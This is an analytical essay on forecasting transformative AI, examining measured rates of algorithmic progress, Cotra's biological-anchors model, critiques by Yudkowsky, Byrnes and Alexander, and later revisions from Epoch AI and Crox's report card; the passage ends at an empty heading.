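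Algorithmic gains should be measured from the algorithms a forecast assumes. Cotra's compute requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, which were already transformers, so gains over LSTMs should not reduce them. In the reconstruction, moving from a 2017-style transformer with Kaplan's balance of model size and data to the methods of 2023 gives a gain of 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10×. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 22 months, which is close to the fastest rate Cotra assumed. Adding the rough estimates for data and tokenisation would shorten the halving time to about 13 months. Both figures leave out gains from anything developers do after the initial training on text.

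Forecasters risk counting the growth of compute twice. If part of h reflects growing budgets, multiplying physical compute by an efficiency gain based on h overstates what those budgets can deliver, unless the new algorithms of the coming decades also have steeper slopes than today's. The error gets worse when compute growth slows, because the advantage over the old reference then stops growing and the measured halving time lengthens, even if researchers discover as much as before.

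### Extrapolating from very small models

These results all come from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which Gundlach, Fogelson and their co-authors trained in three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. The models read passages of only 128 tokens, so the experiments could not show any advantage that transformers have with long texts. The largest LSTM used roughly 10^17 FLOP, by the usual approximation of 6 × parameters × training tokens. On the fitted line, an LSTM would need about 10^25 FLOP to match a well-balanced 2023 transformer, which is eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM trained. Even the 29× figure seems to involve some extrapolation, since the fitted line implies that the LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, also more than the largest one used.

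Small errors in the slope become large errors in the total over such a distance. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The upper end exceeds the 22,000× that the reconstruction is meant to explain. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout this range, so that finding is better supported than the estimate of 3,360×.

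The slope of the LSTM line might also be wrong because nobody has worked out how best to scale LSTMs. The experiments used a tuned learning rate for each kind of network, and a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size. But researchers took years to find good settings for large transformers, and similar effort might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers. Researchers similarly considered the SGD optimiser unsuitable for transformers for a long time, until a 2025 study nearly closed its performance gap with better settings. However, the transformer's exponent of 0.093 lies within the range that an independent study found.

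The experiments did not vary the training data, which could account for the remaining 6.5-fold gap. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from data, which would more than fill it, although they measured benchmark scores and not loss. Their 3.7-fold gain from newer model designs supports the MIT finding that such changes add up to less than tenfold at small scale. But gains from data can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out poor text helps small training runs but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all, so a forecaster who projected the gain from small runs to larger ones would overstate it.

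Mixture-of-experts may be the weakest entry in the reconstruction. Forethought cites one study with a 7× gain over dense transformers at 10^22 FLOP and another with a 20× gain at 10^20, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. The estimates differ widely, but either would make mixture-of-experts a third scale-dependent change, and the example that shows no progress against dense transformers should then show some.

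*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, a halving about every nine months. This is harder to reconcile with slow progress in small models. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the gain comes from replacing LSTMs. Part of the difference may be that training time also falls when software makes better use of the chips, which a FLOP count doesn't capture. The 700-fold figure also covers three years after the last innovations in the MIT study. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the ablations missed something.

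A direct test would compare old and new methods at several large compute budgets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes such a test but leaves it to future work, since it would require frontier models trained at very different scales.

No comparable experiment exists for training after the initial stage. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts, probably also helps more at larger scale. A model has to succeed some of the time to learn this way, and small models may rarely succeed. The evidence is only suggestive, because a controlled comparison would have to hold the many earlier training stages equal.

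### Compute to benefit from an innovation and compute to find it

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed that the transformer's gain depends on scale. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They used results from the original transformer paper to estimate a gain of 20–50×. For example, the best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10^18. They also classed mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent, with a gain of 7–11×.

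Researchers tested five smaller innovations on language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention and sparse attention reduce the resources used by the transformer's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others. FlashAttention performs the same attention calculation but uses a chip's memory more efficiently.

| Innovation | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
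|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The last three combined | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues read these results as confirming their categories, but the evidence is weak. The two compute-dependent innovations improved with size but never beat the baseline, so they may become beneficial in larger models or may only become less harmful. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent innovations fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The experiment cannot show whether that decline would continue, because it tested only two sizes and stopped training well before the models had finished learning.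 It also provides a second test of whether gains multiply. Multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65× and 1.92× at the two sizes, close to the measured 3.48× and 1.80×, so the large overlap in the MIT ablations may not be typical.

An innovation that is useful only with a lot of compute may still take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the original experiments for 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took negligible compute because they only perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so checking them doesn't require a full training run. About half would still have been possible if compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2,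 or hardware at eight H100s.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that limits on compute may slow it substantially. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Barnett counts discoveries and the MIT experiments measure how much the discoveries improve efficiency. Barnett's method gives the transformer the same weight as a minor change to the activation function, and he leaves it to later work to link the compute used to develop each innovation to its benefit. His compute totals also cover only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, so they exclude failed attempts and most of the later work that established whether an idea still helped at scale.

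That later work matters more if the best ideas look ordinary in small experiments. The MIT team points out that an algorithm could even do worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale, and researchers with small budgets would then discard it. Forethought adds that large budgets make good ideas easier to notice, since even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by an obvious margin. On this view, more compute makes existing discoveries more valuable and also speeds up new ones, which is another reason h would not stay fixed if budgets stopped growing.

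Developing innovations has also come to require more compute. Barnett found that the FLOP used in the experiments grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP to develop. But he cautions that his data come from years in which leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Researchers with less would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models. The slow progress at fixed compute in the historical record may therefore understate what researchers would achieve if compute really were fixed.

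## The argument that paradigm shifts break a single rate

The measured rates all come from comparing existing methods, but a forecast for 2040 or 2050 also depends on methods that nobody has invented yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no halving time can account for those future methods.

Yudkowsky (2021) sets out the argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* as a dialogue between himself and several imagined opponents. One of them, "OpenPhil", defends Cotra's report in words Yudkowsky wrote. The dialogue is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person.

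### Two curves that nobody can draw

In Yudkowsky's account, the arrival date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AGI becomes possible in the first year t for which

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

C is the available compute, K is the state of knowledge, and R(K) is the compute required at that state. Forecasters can plot C fairly well, but nobody can measure K or knows the function R, so "neither of these graphs are available". Cotra replaces R(K) with a smooth exponential that has a set halving time. Researchers can check that substitution for image recognition, because they already know how to do it and can count the operations, but they can't check it for AGI.

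Yudkowsky's main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and projected that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did so in 2008, but no AGI followed. Moravec had counted only the compute needed to run a mind, since few AI programs of his day needed a long, compute-intensive training phase, and he could not have known that the field would move to methods that do. Commenters on the dialogue objected that Yudkowsky had misread the forecast. Moravec did not expect a $1,000 machine to have the same computing power until 2030, and one commenter cites a passage in his book where he predicts human equivalence in 40 years, in 2028. The example therefore works better as a warning about overlooking training compute than as a failed prediction.

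In the dialogue, OpenPhil points out that Cotra's model already allows for better algorithms by assuming that the compute required halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky first responds with suspicion, citing an old joke that every AI forecast puts the event 30 years away and suggesting that an adjustable parameter helped the 2020 report land on 2050. This charge is weak when applied to the halving time, because even a halving every eight months barely moves Cotra's central date if her limits on total progress stay in place. Those limits would have been a better target for his suspicion.

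His other response is more substantial. Cotra's calculation has developers train a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters through some 10^13 updates. Yudkowsky expects them to find a different route to AGI, one that uses compute in a different way, and not simply to run the same procedure more cheaply. When OpenPhil asks whether the halving time could cover this too, he applies the rate to the past. A halving every two to three years implies that:

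- methods from before the transformer could match GPT-2, a 2019 model, with about twice its compute;
- the methods of 2006 could play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo;
- the methods of 2006 could match any AI result of 2021 with about 50 times the compute.

Yudkowsky thinks all of this is plainly false. The dialogue's OpenPhil character insists that the model fits the past well, but Yudkowsky leaves its explanation blank because he could not predict what the real organisation would say.

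These tests could support three conclusions. The assumed rate may be too slow because it leaves out rare, large ideas, in which case a forecaster could use a faster one. The average may be about right but the range of possible outcomes far too narrow, in which case a forecaster could widen the distribution. Or a new kind of system may need an amount of compute unrelated to what the old kind needed. No multiplier would then link the two, and the forecaster would need a different model.

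### Is the average too slow?

Other researchers' estimates support Yudkowsky on the first two of his tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used controlled experiments to estimate that the transformer's advantage over the earlier LSTM was about 77-fold for 2017 training runs, far more than twofold. Hernandez and Brown guessed that an older game-playing method could easily have needed 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute, far more than 16 times.

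A shorter halving time would fix only one of these failures. Halving every eight months gives about a 33,000-fold gain over ten years, more than enough to cover the improvement in Go. It would still fall short for the transformer, because most of that gain arrived at once. Two years at this rate gives only an eightfold gain, about a tenth of the transformer's estimated gain.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who otherwise defended Cotra's approach, agreed that 2.5 years per halving was too slow. He thought that figure described normal incremental progress, and that the really important ideas, which come along about once a decade, should make the overall rate faster. Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts as his example of a small shift that could upset the forecast. He did not expect it to succeed, but developers now use it widely. Estimates of its gain range from 2-fold to 20-fold, or about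 two to nine years of progress at Cotra's two-year rate.

If this were the whole objection, forecasters could choose a smaller h. They would also have to raise Cotra's limits, because a single idea that brought a hundredfold improvement would use up all the improvement her short-horizon anchor allows.

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the next 30 years will look like the average, but the two sides probably don't disagree much about the average itself. Late in the dialogue, he suggests that someone in 1960 with unlimited compute might have had to imitate the whole of evolution, at about 10^43 operations, and that knowledge gained since then has reduced the compute needed by ten orders of magnitude. Over about 60 years, that is 33 halvings, or one every 1.8 years, which is close to Cotra's fastest rate. His numbers are illustrative, and he doesn't trust the argument as a way of timing anything.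 He calls it a clever argument for people who insist on biological comparisons.

### An average made of jumps

A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that ordinary research saves 0.1 orders of magnitude of compute a year, and that a major new idea saves another two orders, a factor of 100, once every 20 years on average. If these ideas arrive at random, the total saving after T years is

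orders of magnitude saved = 0.1 × T + 2 × N

N is the number of major ideas, which follows a Poisson distribution with an average of T/20. The average saving is 0.1 + 2/20 = 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, equivalent to a halving time of 0.301/0.2, or 1.5 years. Ten years at that rate would save a factor of 100. The model gives these outcomes instead:

| Major ideas in ten years | Probability | Total saving | Halving time measured over the decade |
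|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 10× | 3 years |
| One | 30% | 1,000× | 1 year |
| Two | 8% | 100,000× | 7 months |
| Three or more | 1% | 10 million× or more | 5 months or less |

The average halving time of 1.5 years is too fast for most decades and much too slow for the rest. A researcher who measured progress over a single decade would most likely find a halving time of three years, twice the true average. Over seven years, the length of the AlexNet record, there is a 70% chance that no major idea appears.

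The size of the jumps determines whether the average is good enough. If each idea saves J orders of magnitude of compute and λ ideas arrive per year, the standard deviation of the total savings after T years is J × √(λT). The table keeps the average at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and changes only whether the progress from jumps comes from many small ones or a few large ones.

| Size of each jump | Average wait | Chance of none in ten years | Saving after ten years (orders of magnitude, mean ± standard deviation) |
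|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26× | 1 year | under 0.01% | 2 ± 0.3 |
| 3.2× | 5 years | 14% | 2 ± 0.7 |
| 100× | 20 years | 61% | 2 ± 1.4 |
| 10,000× | 40 years | 78% | 2 ± 2 |

One halving time describes a field well if it advances through many small improvements, because its progress is nearly smooth. When most progress comes from a few large ideas, the average rate predicts progress in any particular decade poorly. The average is more useful over longer periods, because the expected total grows in proportion to the length of the period, T, while the standard deviation of the total grows only in proportion to √T. But a forecast of transformative AI may cover a period with just one or two large ideas.

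Researchers also can't use the historical record to estimate with much precision how often large jumps happen. If they have seen exactly one in 20 years, a 90% confidence interval for the average wait runs from about four years to about 390. The 20-year figure in the model is therefore a guess, and any forecaster who adds jumps to a model will have to make a similar one.

The effect on dates depends on hardware and spending, as it does for a constant rate. A gap of 11 orders of magnitude again serves as the example.

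| Growth of physical compute | Crossing at a steady 1.5 years per halving | Crossing if no jump comes first | 80% range with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6× a year | 14.5 years | 17 years (43% chance) | 11 to 17 years |
| 1.5× a year | 29 years | 40 years (14% chance) | 22 to 40 years |

If physical compute grows quickly, the jumps move the date by only a few years, because that growth closes most of the gap whatever researchers discover. If it grows slowly, the range of possible dates covers nearly two decades, even though every number in the model is known exactly.

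### Replies from the defenders of the 2020 model

Kokotajlo argued that Cotra's framework can absorb this kind of uncertainty. Her anchors already range from the computation in one human lifetime to that in all of evolution, and her algorithmic progress term shifts the whole distribution towards lower compute requirements as ideas accumulate. He considers her six anchors optional and replaces them with his own probability distribution for the compute required when he uses the model. He also suggested adding a term for the chance of a paradigm shift.

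The existing spread hides some of the effect. Over 30 years, the jumps in the example have a standard deviation of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Cotra aimed for an uncertainty of about five orders in either direction in the compute requirement itself. If five orders is one standard deviation, and the two sources of uncertainty are independent, including the jumps raises it only to about 5.6. If five orders is two standard deviations, including them raises one standard deviation from 2.5 to 3.5, a more noticeable increase. The requirement with 2020 algorithms is unknown but fixed, while jumps can only lower the requirement in later years and widen its range with every decade.

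Karnofsky replied that he uses the model to set bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it. He accepted that the comparisons with biology are loose and rely on a lot of guesswork. But he guesses that human engineers will need no more computation than evolution needed to produce human intelligence, and the evolution anchor alone implies a roughly 50% chance of transformative AI this century. A paradigm shift to a method that needs less computation would not invalidate this kind of bound.

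The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of how much computation evolution performed. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms of Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP, which counts what nervous systems computed but leaves out the environment in which animals evolved. One critic estimated that simulating the environment would add less than 10^30 FLOP, a negligible amount. Another used the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun to estimate 10^45, and simulating the planet molecule by molecule would take about 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt preferred a less efficient conversion from energy to computation, which gave about 2 × 10^40. Most of these values support Karnofsky's use of the model, but a bound that no developer could reach for many decades is little help in predicting the years that concern most forecasters.

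Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the dispute in 2022 and took a position between the two sides. He thought compute had driven progress reliably enough for Cotra's report to count as some evidence, but the report changed his expectations very little.

Another reply is that knowledge may mostly follow compute, in which case a forecaster can project it without measuring it directly. Carl Shulman, in the comments on the dialogue, argued that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort going into AI has grown by only a few, and that better hardware made many software advances possible or worthwhile. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, answered that the number of researchers determines how fast algorithms improve, not how good they are, so a constant research effort can still produce very large changes. Shulman's argument supports a smooth trend more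 strongly for methods that researchers find by running larger experiments than for ideas that would have worked on much older machines.

### When no multiplier connects the old and the new

In the jump model, each new idea divides the compute needed to reach a goal by some factor. This assumes that the old method could have reached the goal with enough compute, which is false for many goals.

A comparison of chess programs described by Paul Christiano shows how the problem arises. Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. A much later program could have won the same title with about 50 times less compute, so at the 1995 level of play, better software was worth a factor of about 50. Better hardware was worth a factor of well over 1,000. At the 2015 level of play, software looks far more important than hardware, because bigger machines alone can't make the old program play that well.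 The factor of 50 is correct for the old target, but it can't be used to estimate how much compute the old program would need to reach the new one.

Mark Xu, also in the comments, proposed as an explanation that each algorithm has a range of compute within which more compute improves results, and that returns fall off steeply above it. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one may be only slightly better. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving at scales where the old one has stopped. Yudkowsky cites a 2007 contest to predict film ratings for Netflix. The winning entry averaged 107 models because researchers had no standard way to get better results by putting the same effort into one larger model. Wider neural networks helped little at the time, and deeper ones didn't work.

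Xu thought a forecaster could still convert compute in any future year into an equivalent amount of compute with 2020 algorithms, at a rate that changes smoothly. Kosoy asked what such an equivalent would mean if 2020 algorithms stopped improving before they reached the goal, since matching the new method might then take an astronomical amount of compute. She also saw no reason why the relation between compute and performance for one kind of algorithm should hold for another. Xu admitted that the starting estimate might be as wrong as an estimate of how many watts AGI would need with 1950 technology. He took this comparison from Yudkowsky. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year computers first had 20 watts available.

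The disagreement depends on whether the methods of 2020 could produce transformative AI at all. Kokotajlo thought that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, and he reported Cotra's probability for that as 50%. If he is right, the gain from later discoveries is, at least in principle, a multiplier that can be expressed in halvings. Otherwise, the requirement in 2020 was effectively infinite, and no number of halvings would make it affordable. Cotra's category of "breakthrough" progress covers this second case, but only within the 10% probability she placed outside her anchors.

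A model that takes this possibility seriously needs two requirements instead of one. Once a new method exists,

requirement = the smaller of R_old(t) and R_new

R_old falls at the usual halving rate. The forecaster draws R_new from its own probability distribution and needs another distribution for the year somebody discovers the method. If R_new is more than developers can afford, they must wait for better hardware and bigger budgets, much as in Cotra's model. If R_new is already affordable, AGI can follow as soon as researchers get the method to work, and the halving time does not affect the date.

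### Byrnes's case for a very cheap successor

Byrnes (2025) holds an extreme version of this view. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that large language models (LLMs) will never reach AGI, however much developers scale or refine them. He expects AGI to come from a different kind of learning algorithm that works more like the human brain. He later broke down progress in language models and found rather slow gains in learning algorithms.

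His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and learns language, vision, movement and reasoning. The algorithm can't be very complicated, because the instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a fairly small genome. People with this same brain design also invented farming, science and computers, none of which it evolved to do. Neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories of how the cortex works, and simulations based on them do nothing impressive. He infers from this that a powerful and fairly simple algorithm has yet to be discovered.

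Byrnes then argues that today's curves of performance against compute are "just irrelevant" to a brain-like algorithm. LSTMs and transformers already follow different curves, and he expects this one to differ from both. He guesses that about one gaming graphics card could run human-level AGI at human speed, and even train it from scratch. He also guesses that training would take 1,000 times less compute than developers used for LLMs in 2022. If a 2022 model took 10^24 FLOP to train, the AGI would take 10^21, which a single H100 could perform in about 12 days.

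Cotra's medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, 13.5 orders of magnitude above Byrnes's figure. At one halving every two years, it would take 90 years to get from her figure to his. Calling that drop a fast rate of progress would make little sense. If Byrnes is right, developers could already afford the training run many times over and would lack only the algorithm. He therefore doesn't derive his timeline from compute. He puts AGI "probably 5–25 years" away and adds that nobody really knows.

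He also expects little warning. He thinks that once the new method does anything that looks relevant to AGI, reaching an AI far more capable than people would take zero to 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two years. Benchmark scores and training budgets would follow the old paradigm until shortly before that AI arrived, so a halving time fitted to them would miss the change.

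The existence of the brain is good evidence that a better learning algorithm is possible. It is much weaker evidence about how much compute the algorithm would need on computer chips, and weaker still about when anyone will find it. The compute figure depends on Byrnes's views about which computations the brain performs, which he defends elsewhere. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* complained that the piece mixes fairly uncontroversial points with controversial claims that only Byrnes's intuition supports. Another commenter, who had worked on models of brain structures beneath the cortex, expected the main gap between people and LLMs to come from LLMs lacking anything like those structures. If so, AGI might be an LLM with some additions, and more of the present trend would carry over.

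Byrnes considers the objection that somebody would have found such a profitable algorithm by now. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large rewards, but gives a few examples of ideas that came much later than they could have, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unsolved despite a long-standing $1 million prize. These examples show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered for decades, which supports his claim that such an algorithm may exist, but they give little reason to expect its discovery within 25 years.

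### Earlier or later

Critics who agree that paradigm shifts undermine Cotra's forecast disagree about whether to move it earlier or later. In their summary of the criticisms, Ahuja and Schmidt attribute drastically shorter timelines to Yudkowsky and a possible delay of more than 30 years to Jennifer Lin, who wrote a separate review of Cotra's report.

Yudkowsky argues for an earlier date because knowledge accumulates and seldom disappears, and because developers look for the route that takes the least compute and time. Any one route known today is therefore likely to need more compute than the one they end up taking. He compares Cotra's estimate with the earlier one that AGI would require repeating evolution. He argues that people could have predicted that a method needing less compute would replace that plan, though not that it would be gradient descent, the procedure that now trains neural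 networks.

Yudkowsky's imagined opponents object to this reasoning. If the 2020 methods would work with the amount of compute Cotra specified, her date is a soft upper bound, and cheaper methods can only bring AGI forward. But Yudkowsky also says those methods would probably fail. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. In that case, they argue, Cotra's date is not an upper bound, and he has no grounds for calling it too late. He concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He says that the biological estimate gives very little information about the date, and that he separately believes AGI will come before 2050.

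A paradigm shift therefore brings transformative AI forward if existing methods would also get there, and can delay it if they would not. Suppose that existing methods would become affordable in 15 years, and that a cheap new method arrives at random, after 20 years on average. If either method is enough for transformative AI, it arrives within 15 years. If only the new method works, there is a 47% chance that it takes longer than 15 years and a 10% chance that it takes longer than 46. The median is about 14 years in both cases. Lin's long delay and Yudkowsky's early arrival are compatible with the same view of how often large ideas appear.

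Lin's other criticisms also imply later dates. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe them, rerunning evolution would require a sufficiently rich environment, a range of possible brain designs like the one evolution searched, and a way to connect the two so that selection could act. Cotra's figure leaves out the computation needed for all three. Lin did not think simulating an environment would be a technical obstacle, but she thought it could take a significant share of the total computation. This weakens the fallback argument that evolution's method would work if everything else failed.

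Kokotajlo agreed with OpenPhil on the upper bound. He found it hard to believe that AI in 2040 would still resemble the enormous networks behind Cotra's medium- and long-horizon anchors, and expected researchers to have found something considerably better by then. He also thought existing methods had a good chance of working with enough compute, so he treated those anchors as upper limits and expected AGI earlier than her median estimate.

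### How long the next shift might take

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI need not be far away even if it requires a paradigm shift, contrary to what people who expect such a shift often conclude. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will, at the median, last that long again. The transformer is nine years old, which suggests nine more years until an advance of similar size. Counting instead from the start of modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, gives 16 years.

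The rule also gives a range. If something has lasted a years so far, the chance that it lasts at least another r years is

a / (a + r)

Lindy's law gives a 25% chance that the wait is shorter than a/3, which is three years for a shift the size of the transformer and about five for one the size of deep learning. Alexander notes that people who think LLMs alone will be enough expect AGI about that soon. There is also a 25% chance that the wait is longer than 3a, which is 27 and 48 years respectively. Lindy's law is therefore as good an argument against ruling out a long delay as it is against dismissing the near term.

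Readers objected that the method extrapolates from one data point, and that its predicted wait gets longer every year that no shift comes. Defenders replied that this is reasonable when the underlying rate is unknown, since each year without a shift is evidence that shifts are rare. It is harder to answer the objection that forecasters know more about the rate than this. Alexander's own list includes a gap of 43 years between multi-layer networks and modern deep learning, then one of seven years before the transformer, followed by training on human feedback in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024. The intervals shrink, but perhaps only because people remember small recent advances and forget small old ones. The calculation also gives a date for the next shift of a certain size, but AGI may need a particular idea, or several, and that shift may not provide it.

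Alexander expects a new paradigm to cause little delay after its discovery. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that time to building up compute that now exists. As long as LLMs keep improving with scale, the leading companies have little reason to pursue anything else. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out the proposals they already have, after which progress would resume where LLMs left off, at the same rate.

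If progress stays continuous through a paradigm shift, as Alexander expects, a single rate could still work, because a forecaster could extend the present trend without knowing what the shift will be. Byrnes instead expects a new method to look useless beside LLMs until shortly before it overtakes them, using far less compute. The best-measured shift so far, from LSTMs to transformers, fits neither description. In the controlled experiments, transformers had only a modest advantage over LSTMs in the smallest models, roughly as Alexander would expect. But transformers' reducible loss then fell about 40% faster with each increase in compute, so a forecaster who had extended the LSTM trend would have had the wrong slope from then on.

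## What has happened since the 2020 forecast

Nobody has built transformative AI, so it is too early to say whether Cotra's median date was right. In 2026, Scott Alexander checked her growth rates on Astral Codex Ten and considered whether anything since 2020 resembled the paradigm shift that Yudkowsky expected. He concluded that the forecast now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, and that no paradigm shift had happened. Other researchers dispute the rate he relied on for the first conclusion, and the second depends on whether the "reasoning" models that appeared in late 2024 count as a paradigm shift.

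### A report card on the growth rates

Alexander took his figures from John Crox's 2025 report card, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. Crox examined a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extends Bio Anchors by letting AI systems speed up AI research. Alexander also applied most of the criticism to Cotra.

| Growth per year | Expected by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | 2.8× | 3.6× |
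| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8× forecast for physical compute is the older forecast for effective compute divided by the one for algorithms. Alexander judges that Cotra and Davidson came close on budgets and the price of computation, and left out only the growing length of training runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that the time spent training frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. Without that growth, physical compute would have grown about 2.6× a year, slightly less than the forecast 2.8×. Training runs may soon stop getting longer, because runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic and companies are on course to reach that length around 2027.

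Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Alexander blames Cotra's reliance on the AlexNet study, since matching AlexNet was an easy target with little room left for improvement. Cotra added to the error by lowering the study's rate of 1.7× a year, equivalent to a 16-month halving time, to about 1.3×. Keeping the measured rate would still have left her well short of 3×.

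Some early critics had questioned how the forecast handled algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parameters, and gave algorithmic progress as a secondary example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with two more years of data, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it treated the rate as a single value.

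Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes, and the growth rates were only one of them:

| Version of Davidson's model | When AI could automate the whole economy |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| With a lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| With both changes | late 2028 |

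The 2030 figure is the average of scenarios that include both changes and range from 2026 to 2035.

Crox lowered the requirement from 10^36 effective FLOP to 2 × 10^32 because he estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, so the distance left depends on where current systems fall on that scale. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data and says it could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. This estimate alone moves the date more than the new growth rates do. Those rates also include faster growth in physical compute, so better algorithms explain only part of the move from 2040 to 2034.

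### If the 3× rate is wrong

Epoch AI's growth rate for algorithms is complicated and disputed, although Crox calls the switch to Epoch's rates "straightforward and uncontroversial". The rate is a rounded version of Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that their data cover 2012 to 2023 and focus on the initial training on text. Most of that period came before Cotra's forecast, so the comparison shows that she chose a slower rate than later researchers found in largely older data. It provides little evidence of how fast algorithms improved after 2020.

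The MIT training experiments give another reason for doubt, because they suggest that part of the 3× comes from growth in compute. With a 2017-style transformer as the baseline, which suits Cotra's requirements better than older networks do, the experiments imply that the compute needed halves every 22 months, or every 13 months with rough allowances for better data and tokenisation. The table applies these rates to the gap of 11 orders of magnitude from the earlier examples, with no limit on total progress.

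| Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× a year | 1.3× (expected before) | 3.6× a year | 20 years |
| 3.6× a year | 1.3× (expected before) | 4.7× a year | 16 years |
| 3.6× a year | 1.5× (22-month halving) | 5.3× a year | 15 years |
| 3.6× a year | 1.9× (13-month halving) | 6.8× a year | 13 years |
| 3.6× a year | 3.0× (Epoch AI) | 10.7× a year | 11 years |

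With Epoch AI's rate, correcting Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress brings her forecast forward more than correcting her estimate of physical compute does, as Alexander says. With a 22-month halving time, the algorithmic correction brings it forward by only about one year, while the physical compute correction brings it forward by more than three. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress would then have been a little slow but reasonable, and something else would have to explain why AI has advanced faster than her forecast suggested.

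One possible explanation is that she set the compute requirement too high. If effective compute had grown 5.3× a year rather than 10.7×, it would have grown about 70 times less over six years, and today's systems would have reached their present level with far less of it than Epoch AI's figures imply. That would be a reason to expect transformative AI to need less as well. Crox's second change works this way, since it measures the remaining distance from what current systems can do. A forecaster can bring the date forward by raising the rate or lowering the requirement, and fast recent progress doesn't show which was wrong.

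If much of the 3× came from better data, the rate could still describe the past correctly, since developers did need less compute for a given result. It would be less certain to hold in the future, because progress would depend on how much good text remains to be found and how much companies will pay experts to write more, and a halving time measures neither. Crox allows for doubts about the rate in his conservative scenario, where algorithms improve only 1.5× a year and full automation comes in the mid-2030s. That scenario also assumes slower hardware growth and a higher compute requirement, so it doesn't show the effect of the rate alone.

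Alexander also claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. In her model, this takes two corrections, because a faster rate of progress barely changes the date unless her limits on total improvement are also removed. Current expectations are themselves forecasts and could be mistaken, so matching them would not show that the corrected model is right.

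### What a forecasting tournament expected

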